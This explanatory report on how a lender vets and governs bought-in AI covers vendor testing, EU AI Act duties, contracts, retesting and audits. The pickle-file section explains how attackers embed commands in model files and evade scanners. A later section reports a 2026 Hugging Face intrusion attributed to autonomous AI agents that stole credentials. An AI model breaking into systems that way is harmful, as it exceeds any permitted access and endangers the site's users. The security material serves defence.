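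The vendor will not explain how the filter works, but the lender can still investigate why it fails. The 2011 guidance advised banks that could not see inside a product to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Sensitivity analysis means changing the input slightly and observing the output. The lender could take letters the filter handled correctly and put spaces in the account number, split it across two lines, or replace a zero with the letter O. If the last change makes the filter fail, misread digits probably explain the poor result on scans.

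Benchmarking means comparing the product with an alternative. A simple program that deletes every run of eight digits might catch 168 of the 200 letters, including 12 that the filter missed. The filter would be only slightly better than a few lines of code, and the two together would catch 188, or 94%. The lender would also have to run both on letters without account numbers, because the simple program might delete reference numbers that the router needs.

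### Why opening a model file can run code

The base model, unlike the filter, which is supplied as a service, arrived as files, and opening a file can be dangerous. Many developers save models with pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and Python carries them out as it opens the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can include one instruction that fetches the function for sending commands to the operating system and another that runs it with a command of the attacker's choice. The attack happens before anyone has tested the model on a letter, and the model may work normally afterwards.

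Such attacks have happened. *PickleBall* (2025) cites a report by the security company JFrog about models on Hugging Face that targeted data scientists with a silent backdoor, a hidden way into their computers.

Safer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store only data in a fixed layout, with no instructions for Python to run, but they have not replaced pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular of the 929 had 7.2 million downloads a month, so a well-known supplier or a large number of users does not guarantee a safe format. The study counts files that could carry an attack, and most of them are presumably harmless.

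An organisation that needs a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which refuses any function not on an approved list, or examine it first with a scanner. Both have had trouble telling attacks from ordinary models:

| Tool | How it works | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall (loader) | Allows only approved functions | Failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models |
| PickleScan (scanner) | Compares functions with lists of safe and risky names | Flagged 177 of 706 harmless files |
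| ModelScan (scanner) | Looks for risky names | Could scan only about 70% of files |
| Fickling (scanner) | Flags names that are not on a safe list | Flagged nearly all harmless files |
| DITTO (scanner) | Simulates the loading process and judges how the file uses each function | Flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless files; found all 92 malicious ones |

Lists of function names work badly because a harmless model and an attack may use the same function. Attackers can also hide the name. Qin and colleagues did this by altering a lookup table during loading so that a harmless-looking code number referred to a dangerous function. ModelScan missed every file that used this method.

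DITTO's results are impressive, but its makers also assembled the test files, and attackers who know how it works will try to evade it. False alarms also matter, because staff soon ignore them. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, and about a third of the scanned files in the study carried a "caution" label. Another 21 carried an "unsafe" label, but Qin and colleagues count them all as harmless.

The lender should choose a Safetensors version of its base model if one exists. It should reach the download page through the developer's own website, since anyone can open an account with a similar name, and then check the file's hash or signature. If only a pickle file is available, the lender should scan it, open it on a computer with no customer data or network connection, and save the model in a safer format. A programmer should read any extra scripts that come with the model before the lender runs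 them, because a safe file format doesn't protect against those.

A model can be bad even if its file is clean. Screening data and running ordinary tests cannot rule out behaviour that somebody planted in the model or that the model inherited from an earlier one. Even the signed training records that Vandendriessche and colleagues proposed in 2026 would not reveal poisoned data.

### Hosted service or downloaded model

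The lender's two main suppliers present it with nearly opposite problems:

| | Hosted filter | Downloaded base model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | The vendor can change it overnight, and old test results may no longer apply | The file stays the same until the lender replaces it |
| What the lender can examine | Inputs and outputs | Also the file, the settings and the model's internal calculations |
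| Customers' letters | Go to the vendor | Stay on the lender's computers |
| Malicious files | Mainly the vendor's problem | The lender's problem |
| Repairs | The vendor can fix a fault for every customer | The lender has to find and fix it |
| Someone to ask | A vendor under contract | Perhaps nobody |

A downloaded model is easier to assess thoroughly, and the assessment stays valid for longer. But the model needs staff who can run it securely, so a small organisation without them may be safer with a good hosted service.

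The industry groups argue that frequent updates have made a single check before adoption much less useful. They want banks to concentrate on the most serious risks, monitor suppliers continuously and have "circuit breakers", such as a way to switch to manual work. This approach suits the filter, because a clerk can see its mistakes within a week, but is much less suitable for a loan scorer. Borrowers may take years to default and a wrongly rejected applicant may never complain, so the lender needs most of its evidence before it starts using the scorer.

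### How much evidence is enough

The amount of evidence should depend on the harm. Compare a writing assistant that suggests phrases to staff, who read every letter before sending it, with a bought-in loan scorer:

| | Writing assistant | Loan scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's records | Licence, privacy terms and a basic description | Data sources, known faults, and test results for different groups |
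| Unanswered questions | A list | A test, a safeguard or a signed acceptance for each one |
| The lender's own test | Staff try it for two weeks and note mistakes | Thousands of past loans with known outcomes, checked by people who did not choose the product |
| Source | A known supplier | Also the origin of any outside model inside the product |
| Start | The owner approves it | It runs beside the existing method for some months without affecting decisions |

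Finding rare but serious failures requires large tests. If a model gets through n cases without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n. The lender would need to test about 3,000 letters without a miss to be reasonably confident that the filter misses fewer than one in 1,000. If it cannot collect that many, it should assume that the failure will happen and limit the damage.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that found significant deficiencies in a model was not to use it, or was to use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. If they were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model.

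It makes sense for the lender to keep using the filter only for typed letters, where it does about as well as the vendor claimed, and have clerks black out the numbers on scans. If a competitor's filter does clearly better on the same 200 letters, the lender should switch to it. The lender should refuse any filter whose vendor will not say what happens to the letters, however well the filter scores. It should record the reason for its decision, the conditions, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

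### What changed in the bank guidance

The 2026 guidance keeps the principle that a bank should validate models it has bought, but drops most of the instructions:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's evidence | Require design evidence, test results and stated limits | Understand the model's soundness, design, development data and performance |
| Opaque products | Rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | The same principles apply, even if the vendor withholds code, data or methods |
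| Customisation | Document and justify it | Document, justify and evaluate it |
| Who validates | Generally people with no stake in the outcome | Inside or outside parties; rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
| Frequency | Review every model at least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Loss of the vendor | Have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |

The agencies acknowledge that a bank using an opaque product may not receive everything it would have if it had built the model itself. They still describe validation as important to managing risk, and expect banks to keep monitoring the model and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. Unlike in 2011, they do not recommend particular methods for opaque products, so the guidance offers little practical help to a bank that has received nothing from its vendor.

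Only the passage on customisation has become slightly more demanding. A bank that adapts a vendor's model should evaluate the adjustments as well as explain them. For the router, the lender could use the before-and-after test results that NIST already suggests keeping. An increase in accuracy from 71% to 93% after fine-tuning would be good evidence for the change, but an increase from 92% to 93% would be a very small gain for a good deal of extra record-keeping.

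The new guidance also has less force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats their assurance that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that it becomes unsafe. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that examiners had applied the old guidance more rigidly than its writers intended, especially at small banks. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, advises banks that depend heavily on vendors to think carefully before going without contingency plans, which the new guidance does not require.

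Flexible guidance puts buyers at a disadvantage when they negotiate with vendors. At the industry groups' roundtable, banks said detailed guidance on third parties helped them in negotiations because they could point a reluctant vendor to the passage that required the information. A bank has a weaker case when it tells a vendor it is "developing an understanding" of the product than when it can cite a list of required information.

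### The gap for generative and agentic AI

The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) from the 2026 guidance. They call both "novel and rapidly evolving", and tell banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks therefore still have obligations when they use these systems. But the guidance on validating vendor models does not cover them, even though they are the models banks now find hardest to validate.

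The main criticism, made in an opinion article in American Banker, is that the agencies put nothing in place of the 2011 guidance. The article accepts that the guidance suited large language models poorly and that removing it made sense. Its biggest concern is agents that work together. Under the old guidance, each model had an owner, a validator and limits on its performance. When one agent's output becomes the next one's input, a mistake can spread through the whole process without any single model appearing to fail. A participant in the industry groups' roundtable also cited the exclusion as a change that could weaken how banks manage third parties.

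Others think the gap matters less. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) reports that regulators think the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, and adds that banks must face its risks anyway. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners have some of the tools they need. Examiners had already begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026).

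Regulators have since filled part of the gap. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. The OCC's November framework is written for its own examiners, focuses mainly on generative and agentic AI, and sets no expectations for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The three federal agencies have also said they will ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

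Fast change justifies leaving out specific test methods and intervals, but not general principles that apply to any technology, such as understanding a vendor's product and checking its results. The agencies could have extended those principles to generative AI with little apparent downside, since they had already made them non-binding. The best counterargument is that non-binding guidance tends to be treated as binding in practice. Banks at the roundtable complained that examiners use flexible guidance as a checklist, and American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office found the 2011 guidance was legally a rule.

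The exclusion also produces odd results. If the lender is a large bank and the vendor's filter searches for fixed patterns of digits, the 2026 guidance does not cover the filter, because the agencies exclude simple rule-based software. If the filter uses a trained classifier to estimate how likely each string of digits is to be an account number, the guidance probably applies. If it uses a generative language model, the guidance again does not cover it. The vendor could replace the classifier with a language model in an overnight update, and the guidance would stop applying when the lender most needed to retest the filter.

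## Contracts, model changes and supplier failures after adoption

The lender's test results apply to the versions of the router and filter it tested. The vendor may since have updated the filter, the base model's developer may have released a new version, and either supplier could go out of business. The lender can prepare by negotiating contract terms, retesting after changes and keeping a fallback. It also needs to know which of its own changes would make it legally responsible for another company's product.

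### When a buyer becomes the provider

Most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out three ways in which another organisation can take over that role:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The parties can allocate the duties differently by contract.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
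- It changes the purpose of some other system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank outside applicants for shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the vendor did not plan for these changes in its assessment, the retailer has probably become the provider of a new high-risk system, which needs its own assessment. The lender could easily repurpose the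 applicant scoring in its recruitment software in the same way.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Either change could alter who gets an interview. Whether it counts as substantial depends largely on how broadly the vendor defined the original assessment, so the retailer should ask the vendor which changes that assessment covers.

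A change of purpose may involve no technical work. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by building a tool that sends CVs to a general-purpose AI system and returns a ranked shortlist. It is less clear what happens when a recruiter asks a general assistant to summarise a CV. Until the Commission settles this, the lender could tell its staff not to use the writing assistant on job applications.

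The original provider no longer has a provider's duties for the changed system, but it must help the new provider. Amendments in 2026 specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt from helping if it clearly states that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The lender should check for such a statement before it repurposes a system.

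### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. They would cover the lender's loan scorer but not its router.

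Article 25 exempts suppliers who publish free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. In the loan scorer's case, the software library that the lender used for fine-tuning is exempt, but the base model is not, even though its developer may be exempt under Article 53 from preparing documentation for downstream companies. Read literally, Article 25 requires the lender to sign an agreement with a developer that may not know the lender exists.

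*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes resolving this by limiting the duty to suppliers that contract directly with the provider about the high-risk system. Each supplier would then collect what it needs from its own suppliers. The paper would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had marketed the product for such uses or knowingly accepted them. Article 25 contains no such opt-out for component suppliers.

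The proposal is practical, since nobody can sign a contract with a company they cannot identify. But it would leave the lender with no right to information about the component that most affects the loan scorer's behaviour, because downloading a model under a public licence does not amount to a contract about the scorer. Large suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty, and both of Schnurr's papers belong to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The papers state that the views are Schnurr's own.

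For now, the lender could get the same base model through a cloud company that hosts it and will sign an agreement. The cloud company may know little more than the lender about the training data, but it can commit to fixed versions, security and notice of changes.

Even a supplier with a clear duty does not have to answer every request. Schnurr argues that a request must be necessary for a particular legal obligation, and that a provider can ask for more about components that have more influence on the system's risks. A supplier can therefore easily refuse a request for everything about its training data, but it would be much harder to refuse a provider that has to document accuracy for different groups of applicants and asks which groups the supplier tested.

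### When fine-tuning creates a new general-purpose model

A company that adapts a general-purpose model may also become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with the documentation duties described earlier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this only to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

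The guidelines accept the rule of six operations per parameter per token, by which the lender's base model took 6.3 × 10²³ operations to train. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²³. The lender fine-tuned the model on 40,000 letters. Each example contained about 500 tokens, roughly 400 for the letter and 100 for the instruction that lists the departments, and the lender went through the whole set three times. That makes 60 million tokens:

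6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold is about 80,000 times this amount. The lender would need more than 3 billion letters of the same length to reach it.

If a company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's computation, it uses a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²) for a model without systemic risk, and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The lender's computation is still about 13,000 times below the lower threshold.

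A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification and the new training data. However, if the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models. The rules can apply even if the company only uses the modified model internally, because the Commission counts a model as on the market if it is used for processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights.

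The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The criterion is easy to apply, which matters when thousands of small companies have to check whether they are affected. But it measures the computation used to modify a model, not how much the model's behavior changes. The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A short round of fine-tuning on badly chosen examples can undo much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests while using a tiny fraction of the threshold. The lender therefore still needs to run its own tests, even if falling below the threshold settles a legal question.

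### Terms worth negotiating

The lender has a contract with the filter vendor but only a licence for the base model. Some of the protection it has to negotiate for the filter comes free with a downloaded file:

| Subject | What to ask of the filter vendor | Position with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Test results and known faults for every version | Whatever the developer has published |
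| Notice of changes | 30 days before any change to the model, the rules or the settings | The file does not change, but nobody has to announce faults |
| Fixed versions | The old version stays available for 90 days after the new one starts | The lender keeps the file and its hash |
| Tests and audits | Permission to test the filter and keep the results; a yearly report from an outside auditor | The lender can test as much as it likes |
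| Incidents | Notice within two days of a leak or serious fault | The lender has to follow the news |
| Data use | No training on the letters; deletion after 30 days; the same terms for the vendor's own suppliers | The letters never leave the lender |
| Exit | Six months' notice of withdrawal; written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the letters | The lender can carry on for as long as the licence allows |

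A small customer will rarely get all of these terms. Notice of model changes and fixed versions deserve priority, because without them a change can make the lender's test results obsolete before the lender knows about it. A right to inspect the vendor's premises is worth less to the lender, which probably could not afford to use it, and the auditor's report is a reasonable substitute.

The terms on data use and notice should also cover the vendor's own suppliers. If the filter runs on another company's language model, that company can change the filter's behaviour without any action by the vendor. The vendor cannot give 30 days' notice of such a change unless it learns of it in time, so it needs a similar promise from its supplier.

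A contract is much easier to enforce when it includes numbers. A promise of "appropriate accuracy" would have been little use to the lender when the filter caught 88% of the test letters instead of 95%. The contract could instead specify the acceptance test's sample, scoring method and pass mark, and let the lender cancel without penalty if the filter fails twice.

Several groups have published clauses that buyers can adapt. Inside Privacy describes a set for public organisations that buy AI from outside suppliers. An EU community of procurement specialists updated this set in March 2025 to match the AI Act. The law firm Cooley explains that the clauses are optional and that a buyer can attach them to an existing contract. Sanchez-Graells objects in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clause on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity hardly changed in the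 update, and that the accompanying commentary does little to explain how the clauses fit into a full contract. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) also cover the provider's own suppliers and the events that allow a party to suspend or end the contract.

These templates show what lawyers think a contract should contain. There is much less public evidence of the terms buyers get, because companies usually keep signed contracts confidential.

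Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required EU banks' contracts with suppliers of digital services to cover matters such as data location, help during incidents and termination. For services that support important functions, the contracts must also include audit rights and an exit plan.

### US federal purchasing rules

The US government is a large enough buyer to write its own contract terms. Around the first week of October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued an AI clause for new contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that GSA used a "regulation deviation", which lets agencies use the clause before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October and includes some changes that industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026),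 in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

Suppliers including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had raised serious objections to an earlier draft in August, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). They worried that the clause might exclude open-source AI, and they disliked its "unbiased AI principles", a term from a 2025 executive order that calls for truthful and ideologically neutral output. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that after GSA issued the clause, some of those who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still had doubts about how it would work in practice.

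The concern about open-source AI reflects a general problem with purchasing rules. A contractor can pass the government's terms on only to vendors it has a contract with. The developer of a downloaded model has made no agreement with the contractor, so the contractor must either take responsibility for meeting those terms itself or avoid such models.

The clause builds on policy from April 2025, when the White House budget office told agencies to guard against dependence on a single AI vendor, for instance by securing the right to move their data elsewhere. The office also told them to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent.

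None of this binds the vendor when it deals with the lender. But if the vendor also sells to federal agencies, it will have had to work out how to meet their terms, and the lender can ask for similar ones.

### What should trigger a retest

An organisation that retests everything after every change will soon stop doing so. It is better to decide in advance which changes matter. Schnurr's paper on modifications sorts the changes that can affect a high-risk system's risks into changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation. The same groups work for the lender's router, with the addition of changes in the letters themselves:

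| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The lender fine-tunes a newer base model, or adds another year of letters | Full test on the 500 letters |
| Surrounding system | New wording in the router's instruction; a tenth department; a new scanner | Full test, with new examples for any new department |
| Safeguards | The vendor updates the filter; the lender sends fewer doubtful letters to clerks | Test the filter and the router together |
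| Organisation | Another team takes over the weekly check; a competitor buys the vendor | Review the records, the contract and the named owners |
| Letters | The lender starts selling mortgages; staff send back more than 10% of letters in a month | Test on recent letters |

The tests of connected components matter because an improvement in one can harm another. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses AI systems from two vendors. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and the other monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same patient may now receive a different risk estimate, and the unchanged ward system may raise its alarms too late or too often. Neither vendor had to repeat a conformity assessment, because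 the update was part of the first vendor's approved plan.

The vendor would probably describe this update as an improvement in its release notes, and it did improve the first system. Only the hospital could test both systems together.

### Comparing two versions on the same letters

Suppose the base model's developer releases a new version. The lender fine-tunes it on the same 40,000 letters and tests the new router on the same 500 test letters, with the same instruction and settings. The new router sorts 447 of them correctly (89.4%), compared with 465 (93%) for the old one.

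The lender's first question is whether this drop could be chance. The 95% intervals for the two scores are about 90.4% to 94.9% and 86.4% to 91.8%. They overlap, so a manager might conclude that the versions are about equally good. That would be a mistake, because the comparison ignores the fact that both routers read the same letters. The useful information is in the letters on which they differ:

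| | New router right | New router wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old router right | 435 | 30 |
| Old router wrong | 12 | 23 |

Both versions of the router were right or both were wrong on 458 letters, so those letters do not help the lender choose between them. Of the other 42, the new version got 30 wrong that the old version had got right, and 12 right that the old version had got wrong. If neither version were better, each of these 42 letters would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the lender would expect about 21 in each.

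McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b letters newly wrong and c newly right, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

When two versions are equally good, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 7.7 or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so the new router is very probably worse on letters of this kind. If the lender had treated the two scores as if they came from separate samples of letters, the equivalent statistic would have been about 4.0, just above 3.84.

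The test does not show whether the difference matters. With 1,300 letters a month, an increase in the error rate from 7% to 10.6% would raise the number of misrouted letters from 91 to about 138. The lender's alarm is set at 130 returned letters, so staff would probably have noticed the problem after a month. By then, the router would have delayed about 47 more customers' letters than before.

The lender should also read the 42 letters. If 20 letters were newly wrong and 20 newly right, the statistic would be zero and the score unchanged. But the lender should still reject the update if most of the newly wrong letters reported fraud and most of the newly right ones asked for a copy of a statement.

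The lender keeps the old router and records the comparison, including the hashes of both versions. It might try the new version again after revising the instruction, which it wrote for the old model. But if it tests many revisions on the same 500 letters, it will eventually find wording that happens to suit those letters, so it will need new letters for the final test.

### Silent updates and retired versions

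The lender could reject the new base model because it controls the file, but the filter vendor can install an update without asking and may not mention it. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to updating their documentation for new versions of a general-purpose model, but not to warning customers before a change.

The lender already runs the same 50 letters through the filter every week and looks for changes in the output. If an update changes the output for 5% of letters, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 will be affected. If it changes the output for only 1%, the chance falls to about 40%. Testing 300 letters would raise that 40% to 95%. The larger sample would cost little more than the vendor's fee for processing it, because a program can compare the outputs.

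The lender should first run the letters several times in one day. Some hosted models give slightly different answers to the same input, and the lender needs to know how much variation is normal before it accuses the vendor of changing anything. When the output changes by more than that, a clerk checks whether it got better or worse, and the lender repeats the full test if the clerk finds new misses.

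A supplier may also retire a version. The lender can keep using a downloaded model for years, but without any later fixes. If the model is hosted, the lender must switch by the supplier's deadline, even if the replacement is inadequate. The contract's notice period should therefore be longer than the lender needs to find, test and install an alternative. If that took four months last time, 60 days' notice is too short.

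### Outages and shared suppliers

NIST's framework calls for a plan in case a high-risk third-party system fails. The lender's plan is to have clerks black out account numbers by hand. About 60 letters arrive each working day, so if the clerks can process only a fifth of them, the backlog will grow by nearly 50 a day. Some of the delayed letters will report fraud in progress.

A better fallback is the simple program that deletes every run of eight digits. It caught 168 of the 200 letters in the acceptance test, compared with 176 for the filter, and it runs on the lender's own computers. It would also delete some reference numbers, but for a few days that is a smaller problem than unread letters. Clerks could then concentrate on the scans, where both tools are weakest.

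The obvious alternative is a contract with a second filter vendor. How much this helps, though not what it costs, depends on what the two vendors have in common. Suppose each filter is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If half of each filter's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company that both vendors use, they will be down together for about 44 hours.

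On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services as different as Snapchat, Lloyds Bank and Perplexity, an AI search engine, for much of the day. Amazon traced the fault to the software that maintains the internet addresses of one of its databases. Many of the people affected had no contract with Amazon and no reason to know they depended on it.

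The lender should therefore ask both vendors which cloud company and which underlying model they use. Two filters built on the same language model may also share its mistakes, and a single update could make both worse on the same day.

The router also needs a fallback in case researchers find a serious fault in the base model or its licence turns out to be invalid. The lender could fine-tune a second router from another developer's model. The fine-tuning would be cheap. The Commission's guidelines put the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, one chip would complete 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in about 85 minutes. Most of the cost would come from checking the second model's licence and files and testing the router.

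### The break-in at Hugging Face

The lender also depends on the website from which it downloaded the base model. In July 2026, intruders broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had been involved, and Hugging Face later published a 23-page report (Fortune, 2026).

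The intruders gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, the company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or apps on the site, and it had verified that its published software packages were clean. It advised users to replace their access tokens (the codes that let programs log in to an account) and review recent account activity, according to SecurityBrief UK.

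The consequences for users therefore seem to have been mild, but a company that relied on the site still had work to do that week, and the amount depended on what it had done beforehand.

If the lender had downloaded its base model in the spring and recorded the hashes, it could recalculate them in a few minutes to confirm that its copy had not changed. A company that downloaded a model during the break-in would have needed a hash or signature from somewhere other than Hugging Face, such as the developer's website, to check its copy. Without one, the company had only Hugging Face's statement, made while the investigation was still under way, that it had found no evidence of tampering.

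Companies whose programs downloaded a model from the site each time they started were more exposed. If intruders had replaced the model, these programs would have loaded the altered version automatically, and if Hugging Face had taken the site offline, they would not have started. A program can avoid both problems by loading a local copy and rejecting any file whose hash does not match the recorded hash.

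If the lender had stored its 40,000 letters in a private area of Hugging Face's site, it would have had to wait for the company to say whether anyone had read them. About 600 of the letters still contain a customer's name, so the lender might also have had to notify its data protection authority.

The lender's bill of materials for the router lists six components but omits the site that delivered the base model. The lender should add the site to its inventory, name an owner to receive the site's security notices, and keep a second copy of the base model on separate storage.

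## Auditing the records and what audits have found

The lender's records describe its systems as they were when somebody wrote the entries. Since then, staff have changed settings, vendors have shipped updates and owners have left. An audit compares the records with what is running now and with what the organisation promised to do. The auditors should not have built the systems or written the records.

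### How an auditor works

The auditor first sets the criteria, which may come from a law, a standard or the lender's own policies. Each criterion needs to be specific enough that a system can fail it. For example, an auditor can check whether each system has a named owner, a version or hash that matches the one in use, and a test result less than 12 months old, but "systems should be well documented" is too vague to check.

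The auditor then chooses which systems to check and traces each important claim to evidence. For the complaint router, the auditor calculates the hash of the file on the server and compares it with the recorded one. The auditor also uses the saved results of the November test to count the correct answers, which should come to 465 out of 500.

Next, the auditor reruns the most important tests. With the same letters, instruction and settings, the router should again get 465 right, or very nearly. If it gets 448, something has changed since November, and the auditor has to find out what.

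Auditors can learn things from interviews that they cannot learn from files. The complaints manager may explain that a clerk reads every letter the router classifies with low confidence. The clerk, asked separately, may say that there are too many on Mondays and most go through unread. It helps to ask people to demonstrate a task rather than describe it.

The auditor grades each gap by the harm it could cause, so one untested change ranks above ten blank fields. The auditor also agrees on a deadline and an owner for each repair. When the deadline passes, the auditor checks the repair itself, because a note saying "fixed" doesn't prove that the repair was made.

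### A complete record, a true one and a control that works

Each week, a clerk is supposed to read 50 letters that have passed through the account-number filter and sign a form. The auditor asks for the forms from the past 26 weeks and receives 26, all signed, so the record is complete.

The computer system logs who opens each letter. In four of those weeks, the logs show that nobody opened any of the letters on the form. Those four forms are therefore false, even though every field is filled in.

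The auditor adds 20 letters with visible account numbers to the next few batches to test whether the check works when the clerk does carry it out. The clerk spots 13. Twenty letters are too few for a precise estimate, but the clerk missed about a third of them, so the check is a weak control even if staff record it faithfully.

Reading the forms took the auditor an hour, comparing them with the logs took a day, and planting the letters took several weeks. An auditor who is short of time will be tempted to stop after reading the forms.

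### Checking 30 systems out of 300

Suppose the lender's inventory has grown to 300 systems, most of them AI features inside bought software. The auditor draws 30 at random and finds six whose records do not match what is running:

| System | Entry in the record | What the auditor found | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-payment predictor | Staff decide whom to contact | It has sent texts to borrowers automatically since May | Serious |
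| Complaint router | Instruction text 7 | Instruction text 8, which nobody had tested | Serious |
| Call summariser | Recordings deleted after 30 days | The setting is 365 days | Serious |
| Fraud-alert service | Vendor's version 4 | The vendor moved to version 5 in August | Moderate |
| Invoice reader | A named owner | The owner has left the company | Minor |
| Website chatbot | In use | Somebody switched it off in June | Minor |

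Six out of 30 is 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 10% to 37%, so about 30 to 110 of the 300 records are probably wrong. The true interval is slightly narrower because the auditor checked a tenth of the inventory. This is precise enough to show that the lender has a problem, but not to compare its error rate with another company's. To estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points, the auditor would have to check about 135 systems.

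A random sample can also miss the systems that matter most. If 12 of the 300 are high-risk, there is more than a one-in-four chance that a sample of 30 contains none of them. The auditor should check all 12 and report them separately, since adding them to the random sample would distort the 20% figure.

To find AI systems missing from an inventory, the auditor has to start from other sources, such as invoices, and check whether each system found there has an entry. Sampling from the inventory cannot reveal these omissions because it only covers systems already listed.

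### What an ISO certificate covers

Many organisations are never audited this way and rely on a supplier's certificate. A certification body audits an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 in two stages. In the first stage, auditors read the policies, risk assessment and statement of applicability to judge whether the organisation is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for the certification bodies.

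A certificate is therefore evidence about how an organisation manages its AI and does not certify any particular model. The filter vendor could legitimately hold one while its filter caught 88% of the lender's test letters. The auditors would have checked that the vendor has a process for testing and for acting on the results, but would not have tested the filter on the lender's scans.

The certificate's scope can be narrow too. It may cover the office that makes the vendor's invoicing software but not the one that makes the filter. The lender should ask for the certificate's scope, its date and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor left out. The vendor also chose and paid the certification body, which gives that body an incentive to keep the vendor as a customer. This arrangement is normal for management standards, and accreditation limits the abuse.

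### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

A bank examiner has more power than a certification body, because the bank cannot choose another one. On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for looking at banks' use of AI. It has sixteen components in six pillars, and some components belong to more than one:

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the router |
|---|---|---|
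| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Who may change the instruction? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | What happens to a misrouted fraud report? |
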